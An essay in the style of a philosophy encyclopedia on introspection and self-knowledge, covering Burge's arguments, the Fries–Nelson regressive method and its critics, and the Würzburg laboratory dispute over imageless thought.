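The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1988 that a thinker can be certain both that she is thinking and of what she is thinking. Suppose she judges "I am thinking that water is wet". This thought contains the thought that water is wet, so she must think that water is wet to make the judgement, and making it therefore makes it true. Burge called such judgements self-verifying, and *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quotes his example, "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration".

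Burge held that what a person thinks depends partly on her surroundings. Philosophers often illustrate this with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, "twater", which looks and tastes like water. People there say "water", but their thoughts are about twater. If someone moved the woman to Twin Earth in her sleep, then after some years she would think about twater too, without noticing any change. Burge therefore had to explain how she could know what she was thinking without studying the liquid in her taps. He answered that whatever settles which liquid the shorter thought is about also settles it for the longer thought that contains it. When she thinks "I am thinking that ...", she cannot misidentify the thought in the way she might mistake a painted barn front for a barn, because she is thinking the very thought that she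 reports.

This solution covers very little because, as Paul Boghossian pointed out, most judgements about our own minds are not self-verifying. The woman can judge that she believes her keys are in the room without believing it, or that she is afraid of missing her train without being afraid. Judgements about past thoughts are not self-verifying either. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* describes a person who is moved back and forth between the two planets and later hears about the moves, but not when they happened. He cannot tell whether last year's "water" thoughts were about water or twater, although his judgements about his present thoughts are always right.

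Even these correct judgements may give a thinker little self-knowledge. "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even someone who is lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* reports the complaint that self-verifying judgements are "hollow" self-knowledge, because they do not protect a thinker from simple errors in logic. Suppose the woman on Twin Earth remembers swimming in water as a child, sees what she calls water in a glass, and concludes that she once swam in the same liquid. She can say correctly what she is thinking at each step and still not notice that her word "water" has changed meaning.

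### Burge's argument from critical reasoning

Burge gave a broader argument in *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), a symposium with Christopher Peacocke. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes his long interest in how human minds differ from those of other animals. A dog that finds one bowl empty and goes to another is reasoning in some sense. People can also ask whether their reasons are any good, which Burge called critical reasoning. For example, the woman might notice that her only reason for believing that the keys are in the room is that she usually leaves them there. She then remembers that she came in through the garden today, decides that her reason is a poor one, and stops believing that the keys are there.

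Burge's argument goes roughly like this:

1. We sometimes reason critically, which involves reviewing our own beliefs as our own, along with our reasons for them.
2. Such a review can give us reasons to keep those beliefs, change them or give them up.
3. It could not do so unless we were entitled to our judgements about what we believe.
4. So we are entitled to those judgements.

Burge used "entitlement" to mean a kind of justification that a person can have without being able to explain it. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, says that entitlement requires the judgement to be of a kind that is reliable in normal circumstances and permissible for the person to make. The woman therefore does not need to prove that she believes what she says she believes.

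The argument depends most on the third premise. If the woman were only guessing that she had a certain belief, finding fault with that belief would give her no reason to change her mind about anything. Burge added that such judgements about our own beliefs must normally be true, because otherwise reflection could not guide those beliefs, but he did not need to claim that the judgements are infallible.

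Peacocke asked whether we are entitled to these judgements because critical reasoning needs them, or whether they can play a part in critical reasoning because we are already entitled to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this problem about the order of explanation to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*. The second answer seems more plausible. A ship's navigator needs an accurate chart, but his need does not make the chart accurate. Burge's four steps can still be sound, because we can infer the entitlement from the fact that we reason critically, just as we can infer from a successful voyage that the chart was accurate without knowing who drew it. But the steps don't explain where the entitlement comes from.

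Burge also drew a stronger conclusion, that observing ourselves cannot be our only way of knowing our own beliefs. He asked readers to imagine a juror who believes the defendant is guilty and then realises the evidence is weak. If the juror knew of his belief only by observation, he would still have to work out how to get rid of it, as he might with a bad habit. Burge thought this further problem does not arise in genuine critical reasoning, because the belief and the review of it belong to the same point of view.

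Gertler disagrees. She compares this juror, who has to keep imagining the defendant asleep in bed before his belief fades, with another who drops the belief as soon as she sees that the evidence is weak. The first juror is like a soldier learning to use a prosthetic arm, who has to think about flexing his biceps to salute, while the second is like the same soldier before his injury, who simply saluted. The important difference is how directly reasons affect the belief, which does not depend on how the juror knows she has it. The second juror could learn of her belief by observation and still drop it at once.

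In *The Agential Point of View*, Sorgiovanni (2019) replies that Gertler has explained the wrong kind of directness. Suppose I listen to you carefully and conclude that one of your beliefs is unreasonable. I may have misunderstood you, so it does not follow that you have a reason to change your mind. If I know my own beliefs by observation, I may misunderstand myself in the same way. Sorgiovanni thinks critical reasoning requires some judgements about our own beliefs that cannot be both reasonable and false. *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* discusses a similar claim of Burge's, that introspective judgements are immune to "brute" errors, which unfortunate circumstances can cause even when a person is thinking well.

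The four steps do not support a conclusion this strong. Sorgiovanni himself describes someone who concludes from his own behaviour that he believes a friend has wronged him, can think of nothing the friend did, and decides that the belief is unreasonable. Sorgiovanni grants that this looks like critical reasoning, and he takes Burge's requirement to come from a norm of reasoning about oneself instead. But if ordinary critical reasoning can start from a fallible observation of oneself, our ability to reason critically does not show that we have a better source of self-knowledge.

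### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

Sydney Shoemaker argued that a rational person could not lack self-knowledge in the way that she might lack sight. He imagined a "self-blind" person, who has normal intelligence and understands what beliefs are but cannot know her own except in the way that others could, for example by watching what she does. His argument can be put in steps:

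1. Suppose that a man called George is rational and has the concept of belief, but is self-blind.
2. George can work out that it is pointless to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", because the second half takes back the assurance that the first half gives.
3. So whenever he is ready to say that it is raining, he will also be ready to say that he believes it.
4. The same goes for his other beliefs, so he will talk about them, and act on what he says, just as everyone else does.
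5. There is then no reason to deny that he knows what he believes, and he is not self-blind after all.

The last step is doubtful. George might only be following a rule to say "I believe it" about anything he would assert. Shoemaker can ask what else self-knowledge would require if George also uses the results to plan and to explain himself to other people. This will not persuade someone who thinks that knowing one's own mind takes more than behaving as if one knows it. The argument also covers only beliefs that George is ready to voice and act on, and not, for example, a resentment that he would sincerely deny.

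Another of Shoemaker's arguments is closer to Burge's. He said that a rational being must be able to revise its beliefs in the light of new experience and remove inconsistencies among them, and that to do this it must be sensitive to what it believes. Gertler points out that neither argument settles how we know our beliefs. David Armstrong, for example, thought of introspection as a kind of inner observation in which the brain scans itself. He could agree that every rational creature has self-knowledge by saying that nothing counts as rational unless its scanner works. Shoemaker himself thought that, in a rational person with the right concepts, part of having a belief is believing that one has it.

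### Do we need to think about our beliefs?

Perhaps we can correct our beliefs by thinking only about what they are about. *Expressivism, Self-Knowledge, and Critical Rationality* gives the example of a woman who finds a hole in a bag of rice and what look like mouse droppings on the shelf, and so believes that there is a mouse. If she discovers that the droppings are caraway seeds, she will become less sure about the mouse. She does this by thinking about rice and seeds, without needing to think about her beliefs. The philosopher David Owens called the extra judgement, that this evidence *ought* to make her less sure, an "idle wheel". If the evidence already makes her less sure, the judgement adds nothing, and if it doesn't, it is unclear how the judgement would help.

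This is a strong objection to the idea that all rational changes of mind depend on self-knowledge. But some evidence is about our believing something, not about the thing we believe. Suppose the woman looking for her keys learns that people in a hurry tend to be overconfident about where they left things. This isn't evidence about the keys, but it gives her a reason to be less sure where they are. She can use that reason only if she knows that she is sure and in a hurry, so thinking about the room is not enough.

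Burge also thought that a critical reasoner must be able to tell whether she is asserting something or only supposing it. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number, in order to refute the idea, must not treat it as one of her beliefs. A simpler ability might be enough here. Psychologists have found that people have feelings of confidence or doubt about their own memories and decisions, and Shea notes that these feelings can affect what a thinker does next even if she lacks the concept of belief and ascribes nothing to herself. Similar monitoring might keep the mathematician's suppositions apart from her beliefs, but it would not let the woman apply to herself a finding about people in a hurry. So critical reasoning of Burge's kind is probably less common than he suggests, but his argument requires only that it sometimes happens.

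Hilary Kornblith has questioned whether reflection is as valuable as philosophers tend to think. He argues that if we ought to check our beliefs because they may be unreliable, then we ought to check the results of the check, and so on without end. He also cites psychological evidence that people who reflect often just find reasons for what they already think. The regress is a problem for anyone who says that every belief needs review, but Burge does not say this. The psychological evidence is more troubling for him, because he argued that our judgements about our beliefs must normally be true if reflection is to make our thinking more reasonable. If reflection rarely makes it more reasonable, his argument is weaker. But people can reflect badly without being mistaken about what they believe. For example, someone who invents bad arguments for astrology is usually right that she believes in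 it.

### Inferring one's own attitudes

Peter Carruthers thinks people are often wrong about what they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that we can introspect inner speech and mental images, but argues that we know our own beliefs and desires the same way we know other people's. When the woman hears herself silently say "They must be here", she takes this to express a belief, much as she would if a friend had said it aloud. She usually has more evidence about herself than about her friend, and she interprets it so quickly that she does not notice.

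Carruthers relies partly on experiments in which people agree to write an essay in favour of a policy they oppose. Those who feel they were free to refuse often report afterwards that they oppose the policy less. Carruthers thinks their attitude has stayed the same and they have misread it. They may instead have changed their minds while writing, and philosophers still dispute whether evidence of this kind supports him.

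If he is right, Burge's four steps could still hold, because a quick inference from good evidence can be reliable, and we may be entitled to rely on it. Burge's stronger claim, that critical reasoning requires something other than observation, would be harder to defend. Matthew Boyle objects to accounts on which we learn what we believe from evidence. *Understanding baseless self knowledge* quotes him as saying that, if someone reported her beliefs on that basis, he would want "to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". Richard Moran makes a similar point with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has decided to stop. If the gambler studies his past behaviour to predict whether he will gamble again, he treats the question as open, though his decision was supposed to settle it.

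Boyle and Moran are right that making up one's mind differs from predicting oneself, but the gambler may have good reason to do both, because he has broken such resolutions before. Gertler's reply to Burge also applies here, since a person could infer that she has a belief and then give it up directly when she sees that the evidence is poor. Carruthers's view adds the risk that the woman will find fault with a belief she does not hold, while the one she does hold continues to direct her search.

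### What she believes and why

Burge's argument gives the woman some entitlement to say that she believes her keys are in the room, but it is less clear that it entitles her to say why she believes it. To review the belief, she has to consider the reasons for and against it. She mentions that she usually leaves her keys on the desk, and she can judge whether that is a good reason even if the belief came from something her sister said at breakfast that she has since forgotten.

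But if her sister's remark is what sustains the belief, the belief may survive when she rejects the reason about the desk. She would then be like Burge's juror, holding a belief she no longer thinks she has grounds for and not knowing what to do about it. Burge wrote of reviewing the reasons one has, which could mean the reasons she would offer for her belief or the ones that actually sustain it. If he meant the reasons that sustain it, people reason critically less often than they think, since experiments suggest that they are often wrong about what causes their choices. If he meant the reasons she would offer, she can still review her belief, but she may have to find out where it came from as anyone else would, perhaps by asking her sister.

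## Can presuppositions be found by self-observation? Fries and Nelson

The woman looking for her keys may rely on principles she has never put into words, and she might try to discover them by watching her own mind at work. Kant believed that such principles underlie all experience, but he did not think anyone could build a science on self-observation. One of his followers, Jakob Friedrich Fries, thought self-observation was the only way to discover them.

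### Kant on inner observation

In *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), Kant holds that a study of nature is genuine science only to the extent that it is mathematical, and that its basic laws must have a certainty that experience cannot give them. In his view even chemistry fails this standard, because chemists had found only regularities, and the study of the mind falls further short. Thoughts and feelings follow one another in time but have no place in space, so mathematics could describe them along only one dimension. Kant thought the mathematics of the mind would amount to about as little, compared with the mathematics of bodies, as the theory of the straight line does compared with the whole of geometry.

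Kant also thought psychology was poorly suited to experiment. A chemist can separate two substances and recombine them. The woman can distinguish her worry from her picture of the desk, but she cannot hold them apart and recombine them at will. She also cannot observe anyone else's mind, and attending closely to her worry may change it. Kant concluded that we can describe the mind but cannot have a science of it.

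Kant's standard would exclude much of modern biology, and psychologists later measured many things, such as how long people take to make a judgement. His worry that observing a mental state disturbs it is harder to dismiss, and it came up again when psychologists brought introspection into the laboratory. But a person might still notice what she takes for granted, which is a more modest task than building a science of the mind. Fries thought Kant had done this himself.

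### Fries's proposal

Fries (1773–1843) taught philosophy and mathematics at Heidelberg and Jena. In his *New Critique of Reason* (1807), he distinguished how we know a principle from how we know that we hold it. For example, Fries thought we know a priori that every event has a cause, because we did not learn this by collecting events and finding a cause for each. But it is a fact about us that we hold this principle. We may never have noticed that fact, and can discover it only by studying how we think.

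English speakers say "a big red bus" and hardly ever "a red big bus", though few of them could state the rule. A linguist discovers the rule by observing which phrases they accept. Her discovery is empirical, but the speakers do not consult observations when they talk. Fries thought that philosophers discover the principle of causality in the same way. The comparison also raises a difficulty for him, because a rule of English is correct only because speakers follow it, whereas "every event has a cause" is a claim about the world.

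Fries also had a general argument about justification. Suppose someone asks the woman to justify a claim. She could insist on it without giving a reason, which is dogma. She could prove it from another claim, but that claim would need a proof too, and so on without end. Or she could appeal to something that is not a claim, such as seeing the keys. This is Fries's trilemma, and he chose the third option, an appeal to what he called immediate knowledge. He thought we have immediate knowledge of basic principles as well as of things we perceive, although we need reflection to become aware of the principles.

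Karl Popper made the trilemma well known in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He rejected Fries's choice because he thought that only a statement can justify a statement. Seeing a needle point to 5 may lead a scientist to accept a report of the reading, but it does not prove the report. Popper's answer borrowed from all three options. Scientists agree to accept some simple reports for the time being, which is a harmless kind of dogma because anyone who doubts a report can test it further. The tests could go on forever, but nobody has to complete them, since they were never meant to prove anything. Experience prompts scientists to accept a report but does not justify it.

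Fries's trilemma is easy to confuse with Hans Albert's "Münchhausen trilemma" of 1968. Albert argued that any attempt to justify a belief leads to an endless regress, a circular argument or an arbitrary stop. Fries's list does not include the circle, and he used his trilemma to argue for a way out, which Albert denied existed. Albert counted any appeal to immediate knowledge as an arbitrary stop. That seems too quick in the case of perception, since seeing the keys on the desk is a better reason to believe they are there than simply insisting that they are. It is less clear that anything comparable to seeing supports the principle of causality.

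### Nelson on the theory of knowledge

Leonard Nelson (1882–1927), a philosopher at Göttingen, revived Fries's ideas at the start of the twentieth century. Nelson (1912), in *The Impossibility of the "Theory of Knowledge"*, argued that no theory could establish whether our knowledge as a whole is valid. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a theory would need a criterion for deciding whether any piece of supposed knowledge is true.
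2. If the criterion is itself a piece of knowledge, its own validity is in question along with everything else.
3. If it is not, we must still know that it is a criterion of truth, and to find that out we would have to apply it.
4. So we would have to rely on the criterion before we had established it.

For example, a pragmatist who says that true beliefs are the useful ones must show that this belief is true. He can do so only by showing that it is useful, which proves nothing unless usefulness is already a sign of truth. Nelson made the same objection to people who appeal to agreement or obviousness.

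Nelson added a second argument, which Woleński (2016), in *On Leonard Nelson's criticism of epistemology*, thinks deserves attention today. A theory that treats all knowledge as doubtful can start only from concepts, and so from analytic judgements, which merely spell out what a concept contains. But the claim that we have knowledge is a claim of fact, which Kant's followers call synthetic. To reach it, the reasoning would at some point have to draw a synthetic conclusion from two analytic premises. Nelson argued that this is impossible, because if the concept of A contains that of B, and the concept of B contains that of C, then the concept of A contains that of C, and the conclusion is analytic too.

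Both arguments work against a theory that begins by doubting everything, but not against someone who takes some knowledge for granted and uses it to test the rest, as when we check our eyesight with a ruler. Many later philosophers would also say that a method can give us knowledge even if we don't already know that it is reliable. A child, for example, learns where things are by looking before she can ask whether her eyes are reliable.

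Nelson did not mean to support scepticism. In his view, the sceptic shares the mistaken assumption that we know only what we can prove. But he also rejected the common argument that "I know nothing" contradicts itself. He pointed out that only "I know that I know nothing" does so. "I know nothing" might therefore be true, although the sceptic could not know that it was.

Nelson held that some knowledge does not consist of judgements. To see a sheet of paper on the table, he does not need the concepts "paper" and "table", though he needs them to judge that it is there. Judgements can go wrong because we put them together ourselves, and they are true when they repeat this immediate knowledge. Causality is more difficult, because we do not perceive that every event must have a cause and cannot derive this from the concept of an event. Nelson thought that either we have no such knowledge, as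 Hume held, or we have immediate knowledge of which we are not immediately aware.

Hume explained our belief in causes by habit. After seeing smoke with fire many times, we expect fire when we see smoke. Nelson answered that habit explains only why smoke reminds us of fire, not why we expect it. A tune may remind someone of an old friend without making her expect him to walk in. Hume treated expecting something as a more vivid way of being reminded of it, but Nelson said self-observation shows this is wrong. He also said that habit can connect two ideas but cannot give us the idea of a *necessary* connection. He concluded that we have immediate knowledge of causality.

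Nelson may be right that expecting something differs from thinking of it vividly. But habit might produce expectations in some other way, and we could not learn by introspection whether it does. Even if habit cannot explain where we get the idea of a necessary connection, we can have the idea without knowing that there are such connections.

### A worked example: the missing keys

Nelson called his way of finding principles the regressive method. In *The Socratic Method*, a lecture he gave in 1922, Nelson (1929) describes a sceptic who spends the evening denying that substances last, then finds on his way out that his overcoat is gone. He goes looking for the coat instead of taking its disappearance as support for his view. Nelson says that by looking for it, the sceptic assumes that "no thing can become nothing". Nelson states this principle without working through the steps that lead to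 it, but they are easy to try on the woman's judgement that her keys must be somewhere in the room.

She begins by removing irrelevant particulars, such as the fact that they are keys, that this is her living room and that she is in a hurry. This leaves the claim that a thing that is no longer where it was must be somewhere else.

Next she varies the case. If she had left an ice cube on the desk instead, she would expect to find a puddle or suppose that the water had evaporated, rather than think that the ice cube must be somewhere else. If her sister had thrown a letter on the fire, she would not look for it, but she would not believe that it had burned without leaving any ash, smoke or heat. So she seems to assume that the material things are made of lasts, although she does not assume that the things themselves do.

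She can then test this principle against other judgements. When her headache goes away, she does not wonder where it is now. If the price of her shares falls, she has lost money, but nobody else need have gained it. So the principle cannot apply to everything she might lose. She ends up with something like "matter can change its form and place but never becomes nothing", which is close to the permanence of substance that Kant defended.

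Nelson insisted that the regressive method is different from induction. Someone who generalises from many missing keys learns something new, and the next case might prove her wrong. He thought the method adds no knowledge and only makes clear what was already in a person's judgement. The example makes this hard to accept, because nothing in "my keys must be somewhere" mentions matter. Someone had to think of matter and then check whether it fitted the ice, the letter and the headache. Kelley Ross makes a similar objection in his editorial note to Nelson's lecture, where he says that principles come from imagination and that questioning can only show whether they contradict our other beliefs.

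The method also leaves several principles possible. The woman would search just as carefully if she assumed only that keys hardly ever vanish. Nelson's moral example has the same weakness. A sceptic about ethics reads that farmers are holding back grain until the price rises, and he is indignant. Nelson says the sceptic has thereby accepted that everyone has an equal right to the satisfaction of their interests. But the sceptic may think only that it is wrong to let people go hungry.

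Nelson called the search for principles a matter of inner experience, but these examples don't require anyone to look inside a mind. Nelson found out what the sceptic assumed by imagining him hunt for a coat, and the woman's sister could work through the ice cube and the letter just as well as the woman herself. This helps Nelson, because most of Kant's doubts about inner observation then do not apply. It also means that the regressive method is not introspection in the strict sense, which requires a method that nobody else could use to learn the same thing.

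### The same method in a group

Nelson recommended doing this kind of search in a group. In his seminars he gave no answers and claimed to ask no philosophical questions. He began by asking whether anyone had a question, and waited if nobody did. He ignored unclear remarks and asked things like "What has this answer to do with our question?" Students had to speak plainly and start from ordinary experience, which he said they found surprisingly hard. When asked for an example, they would choose one set at sea or in the desert. Students in one ethics seminar spent a semester on "Is it not stupid to act morally?" and agreed only that the question did not make sense.

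Nelson had two reasons for teaching this way. First, a student who works back to a principle from her own judgements can recognise it as hers, whereas one who accepts it from a teacher learns only that the teacher believes it. Second, other people may notice when a student is deceiving herself. Nelson's pupil Gustav Heckmann developed the method further and practised it for more than sixty years, according to the Philosophisch-Politische Akademie's *Das Sokratische Gespräch* (2026).

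Nelson probably did not stay as far in the background as he said. In a seminar on logic, the students argued about a "lamp in general" that had the essential features of every particular lamp. Nelson asked whether it ran on gas, electricity or kerosene. They ignored the question for hours, then came back to it and realised that no lamp could have all of these features at once. Nelson says that they found the law of contradiction for themselves, but his question led them to it.

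Agreement in such a group is some evidence that its members share an assumption, though they may share it because they went to the same schools. Their agreement cannot show that the assumption is true, as Nelson himself argued when he rejected agreement as a criterion of truth.

### Facts about minds and valid principles

Kuno Fischer, a historian of philosophy at Jena, objected to Fries in 1862 that nobody can know from experience what is a priori. If Fries observes that he thinks of every event as having a cause, he has learned something about himself, and observation might have shown otherwise. It does not follow that every event has a cause, still less that every event must have one. Kant had already distinguished whether we possess a concept from whether we are entitled to use it.

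Around 1900 Gottlob Frege and Edmund Husserl made a similar argument against philosophers who based logic on psychology, a mistake now known as psychologism. Even if everyone inferred that a curse had caused an illness because the illness came afterwards, it would still be a bad inference. Ernst Cassirer, who attacked Nelson in 1906, held that philosophy must show that principles are necessary and valid, not just find them in our minds.

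Nelson replied with an example from geometry. Euclid's parallel postulate is equivalent to the claim that, through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one parallel to that line. Mathematicians had shown that this cannot be proved from Euclid's other axioms. The postulate is about space, but their result is about the postulate, so they could prove the result without proving the postulate. Nelson thought the same was true of causality. "Every event has a cause" is a principle about the world, and we know it a priori. "We have immediate knowledge that every event has a cause" is about our minds, and we know it from experience. Psychology supports only the statement about our minds. It shows that reason already relies on the principle, but does not prove the principle.

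This is a good answer to Fischer. Observation can show that someone knows something a priori, as when a teacher finds out from a test that a pupil knows there is no largest prime number. But the teacher can say that the pupil *knows* this only because there is a proof. If the pupil had been certain that there was a largest prime, the same test would have revealed a mistake. Similarly, observation can show that people rely on causality, but to call this immediate knowledge, Nelson must also assume that what they rely on is true.

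Fries admitted that we cannot step outside our knowledge to compare it with its objects. The encyclopedia entry *Nelson, Leonard (1882–1927)* quotes his phrase for what we are left with, "reason's faith in itself". Anyone who tries to find something out, including a critic of Fries, must trust her own reason to some extent. But she can still doubt a particular principle, especially if people have been equally sure of principles that turned out to be false.

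### Geometry, matter and causality after 1900

Findings in physics count against the principle from the worked example. In the 1930s physicists observed that an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, can disappear together and leave only radiation, so matter in the everyday sense can cease to exist. A defender can reply that energy is what really lasts, since physicists found that the radiation carried off the energy of both particles. But a person searching for her keys does not have the conservation of energy in mind, and it took experiments to show that the principle needed changing.

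Euclidean geometry had seemed even more secure. Kant thought we could perceive outer objects only in a space that obeys Euclid's axioms. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out geometries without the parallel postulate and found no contradiction in them. Nelson thought this supported Kant, who had never claimed that logic alone guarantees the axioms. But in 1915 Einstein explained gravity by the curvature of space and time, and in 1919 astronomers observed that starlight bends near the sun by about the amount he had predicted. Physicists came to accept that the space around massive bodies is not quite Euclidean.

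A follower of Kant can reply that Euclid's axioms still describe space as we picture it. If so, they describe a feature of human imagination, which is all that Fischer said self-observation could discover. Nelson could also say that people had misstated their immediate knowledge. That is possible, but if he can say it whenever a principle fails, no failure could count against his method. In 1920, Hans Reichenbach concluded instead that physicists need some geometry before they can measure anything, but that they may replace it when their theories change. Körner later objected that nobody can rule out alternatives they have not thought of, and in geometry such an alternative was found.

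Quantum mechanics raised the same problem for causality. Physicists can say how long a radioactive atom is likely to last, but not when a particular atom will decay, and most concluded that nothing determines the moment. Grete Hermann, a mathematician who had been Nelson's student and assistant, went to Leipzig in 1934 to argue about this with Werner Heisenberg, and published her answer the following year.

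Hermann accepted that physicists could not make these predictions and that they need not look for further, hidden causes. But she argued that causality does not require predictability. Suppose a particle of light bounces off an electron and strikes a photographic plate. Nobody could have predicted where it would land, but once it has landed, a physicist can use the theory to trace how it got there. That account will depend on the experimental setup. Hermann concluded that quantum mechanics already supplies causes, but that we can name them only afterwards and only relative to a particular observation.

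Her distinction between causality and predictability is valuable, but her account of the causes is less convincing. It does not explain why the light landed at that spot when the same starting conditions allowed it to land elsewhere, which is what someone who believes that every event has a sufficient cause wants explained. Hermann also found a gap in John von Neumann's supposed proof that there could be no hidden causes, and in 1952 David Bohm produced a theory that makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics but in which hidden causes determine every outcome. So physics has not shown that strict causality is false. But physicists who reject it can still describe their experiments and learn from them, which they could not do if strict causality were a condition of all experience. Hermann kept the principle by giving up the idea that a cause must allow us to predict its effect,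 and atomic physics led her to do this, not the study of her own judgements.

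## The laboratory dispute over thought without images

Kant doubted that anyone could observe her own mind without disturbing it. In 1830 the French philosopher Auguste Comte went further and argued that a person cannot watch herself reason at all, because she would have to split in two, with one part reasoning while the other watched. When the woman searching for her keys turns her attention to how she is working out where they are, she stops working it out and so has no reasoning to watch.

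### Three answers to Comte

John Stuart Mill replied in 1865 that a person can finish a thought and then examine it in memory, and William James took the same view in 1890. The woman would not have to divide herself, because she would reason first and report afterwards. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilhelm Wundt saw two weaknesses in working from memory. She would miss anything in the thought that she failed to remember, and she might mix in things from other memories that she associates with it.

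Franz Brentano answered in 1874 that we can notice our mental states without attending to them. If someone tries to observe her own anger, it begins to cool. But while she is angry with her sister, and thinking only about her sister, she is also aware that she is angry, and this awareness doesn't disturb the anger. The awareness is hard to use as evidence, though, because she can't examine the anger more closely without starting to observe it. If two people noticed different things, they would have no obvious way to decide who was right.

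Wundt, who opened a psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879, thought people could attend directly to mental processes that were simple enough. A patch of red looks much the same whether or not the person looking at it is also studying her experience of it. An experimenter can show her the patch repeatedly, warn her when it is coming, and change its size or brightness one step at a time. Wundt wanted practised observers, and the historian Edwin Boring later reported that Wundt would not publish results from anyone who had made fewer than 10,000 practice reactions. Wundt thought reasoning was too complicated to study this way, so he proposed to study it through language, myth and custom. His answer to Comte is convincing for seeing a patch of red, but Comte had been talking about reasoning, and Wundt largely agreed with him about that.

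### What the Würzburg experimenters did

Edward Titchener, an English psychologist at Cornell University, remarked in *Lectures on the Experimental Psychology of the Thought-Processes* (1909) that to set a limit to experiment is to dare somebody to cross it. The people who crossed this limit worked mostly in Würzburg, in the laboratory of Oswald Külpe, a former student of Wundt's.

In 1901 Mayer and Orth called out words to observers and asked for the first word that came to mind, along with a description of everything they had experienced before saying it. They collected 1,224 associations from four observers, including themselves. Sometimes an observer was sure that something had come between the two words, but could not identify it as an image or an act of will. When Orth heard "mustard", for example, he had what he could only describe as a memory of a familiar expression, and then said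 "grain". He found no trace of the words of this description in the experience itself. Mayer and Orth called such an experience a *Bewusstseinslage*, which Titchener translated as "conscious attitude".

Later that year Karl Marbe tried to find out what turns an experience into a judgement. He gave an observer two objects of the same size and shape but different weights. The observer lifted them in turn, with the same hand and to the same height, and then turned the heavier one upside down. He had made a judgement, since he could be right or wrong, and Marbe asked him to report what had gone through his mind. Other observers sang back the note of a tuning fork or added numbers. To their surprise, the observers could find no common element in their experiences that made them judgements. They did report many conscious attitudes, such as doubt, certainty, or a realisation that a division would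 leave no remainder.

In Henry Watt's more elaborate experiments, published in 1904, he showed observers a printed noun and timed their answers with a chronoscope, an electric clock for measuring very short intervals. Each series used one of six tasks, such as naming a larger class that the thing belonged to or naming a part of it. Watt divided each trial into four phases: preparing, seeing the word, searching for an answer, and having the answer come to mind. In some series he asked observers to report on only one phase. This was a sensible way to reduce the problem with Mill's answer, because they had less to remember.

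Watt found that observers thought about the task at the start of a series but soon stopped, though the task continued to direct their answers. Narziss Ach, who studied the will, gave an example from arithmetic. Someone who sees a 6 and a 2 with a line between them will think of 8, 4 or 3 depending on whether he has agreed to add, subtract or divide, even if he does not think of the instruction when the numbers appear.

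Karl Bühler went furthest, in experiments published in 1907. He asked observers hard questions, or read them aphorisms by Nietzsche and others and asked whether they understood or agreed. The observer answered yes or no while Bühler timed him with a stopwatch, and then described his experience. Bühler had seven observers but relied on the two most experienced, Külpe and Ernst Dürr. One question was "Can our thought apprehend the nature of thought?" Observer K., presumably Külpe, said yes after six seconds. He reported that the question had first struck him as comical and that he suspected a trick. Then he suddenly thought of Hegel's objection to Kant and knew exactly what it was about. "There were no words in it, though, and there were no ideas either", he said, using "ideas" to mean images. The word "Hegel" came to him only afterwards.

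Bühler concluded from reports like this that people have conscious thoughts that contain no sensory images. He regarded these thoughts as basic elements of the mind, like sensations. A thought could be more or less clear, but he considered it nonsense to ask how intense it was or what sensations it consisted of.

Psychologists elsewhere had obtained similar reports. In France, Alfred Binet tested his two daughters, aged thirteen and fourteen, and one of them said that "to-morrow" gave her a vague thought that she could only translate into words and feelings. In the United States, Robert Woodworth asked what substances cost more than gold. One person answered "diamonds" and said that the thought had come before the sound of the word, without a mental picture of a diamond. Titchener accepted that these investigators had independently concluded that the textbooks did not describe thinking adequately.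 This makes it less likely that Külpe's circle had simply persuaded itself of the result.

### Wundt's objection to the method

Wundt attacked the question-and-answer method in 1907 and called studies that used it "counterfeit experiments". He thought that in a proper experiment the observer knows when the process will begin, attends to it closely, and can repeat it under the same and varied conditions. In his view, Bühler's observers could do none of this. They did not know what Bühler would ask, and they needed all their attention for answering. Bühler also could not repeat a question and expect the same thinking, since the observer would remember the earlier answer.

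Most of Wundt's criticism is true of Bühler's experiments. It is less fair to Watt, who repeated each task many times with different words and systematically varied the instructions. Wundt's requirements would also exclude almost any hard thinking, because people seldom know in advance when an idea will come to them. Wundt had shown that Bühler's reports were weak evidence, but that is no reason to think that K. had an image and failed to notice it.

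### Titchener's search for the missing images

Titchener had also studied with Wundt, but *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation* points out that the two men opposed imageless thought on rather different grounds. Titchener favoured using introspection to study thought. He doubted the result because he believed that everything in consciousness consists of sensations, images and simple feelings.

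He was very open about his own mind, which he compared to a picture gallery. When he read about a stately heroine, he saw a tall figure of which only one part was clear, a hand holding up a grey skirt. Even the word "but" brought up an image of the bald head and black shoulder of a lecturer who had used it constantly. Someone with a mind like this may well find it hard to believe in thought without images. But one of his examples also supports the other side. He said that an image of the tide coming in over a rocky beach could stand for the progress of science or for an afternoon's walk. If the same image can stand for either, something else must determine which thought he is having. He replied that the surrounding sensations and images determine it, or sometimes just the state of the brain.

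In an earlier study at Cornell, William Bagley's observers had described how they understood spoken sentences and had reported only sensations, images and feelings. Titchener wondered whether they had been "prejudiced towards sensationalism", the theory he taught, and whether they would have found imageless thoughts if they had trained with somebody who believed in them. So he looked for such thoughts in his own experience of doubting, hesitating and having a word on the tip of his tongue, but found bodily sensations instead. When he sat down at his typewriter, for example, the pressures in his gut and the tension in his back and legs differed depending on whether he was going to prepare a lecture, answer business letters or write to a close friend. He admitted that this search was rough and uncontrolled.

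If the Würzburg observers had such sensations too, Titchener had to explain why they had not reported them. His main explanation was that they had described the wrong thing. New students in a laboratory often make what he called the stimulus error, reporting on the object instead of the sensation. A student comparing two noises, for instance, may judge how far the balls that made them had fallen. Titchener thought Bühler's observers did something similar when they said what a thought was about rather than what it was like. K.'s report is open to this complaint, since most of it concerns Hegel and Kant.

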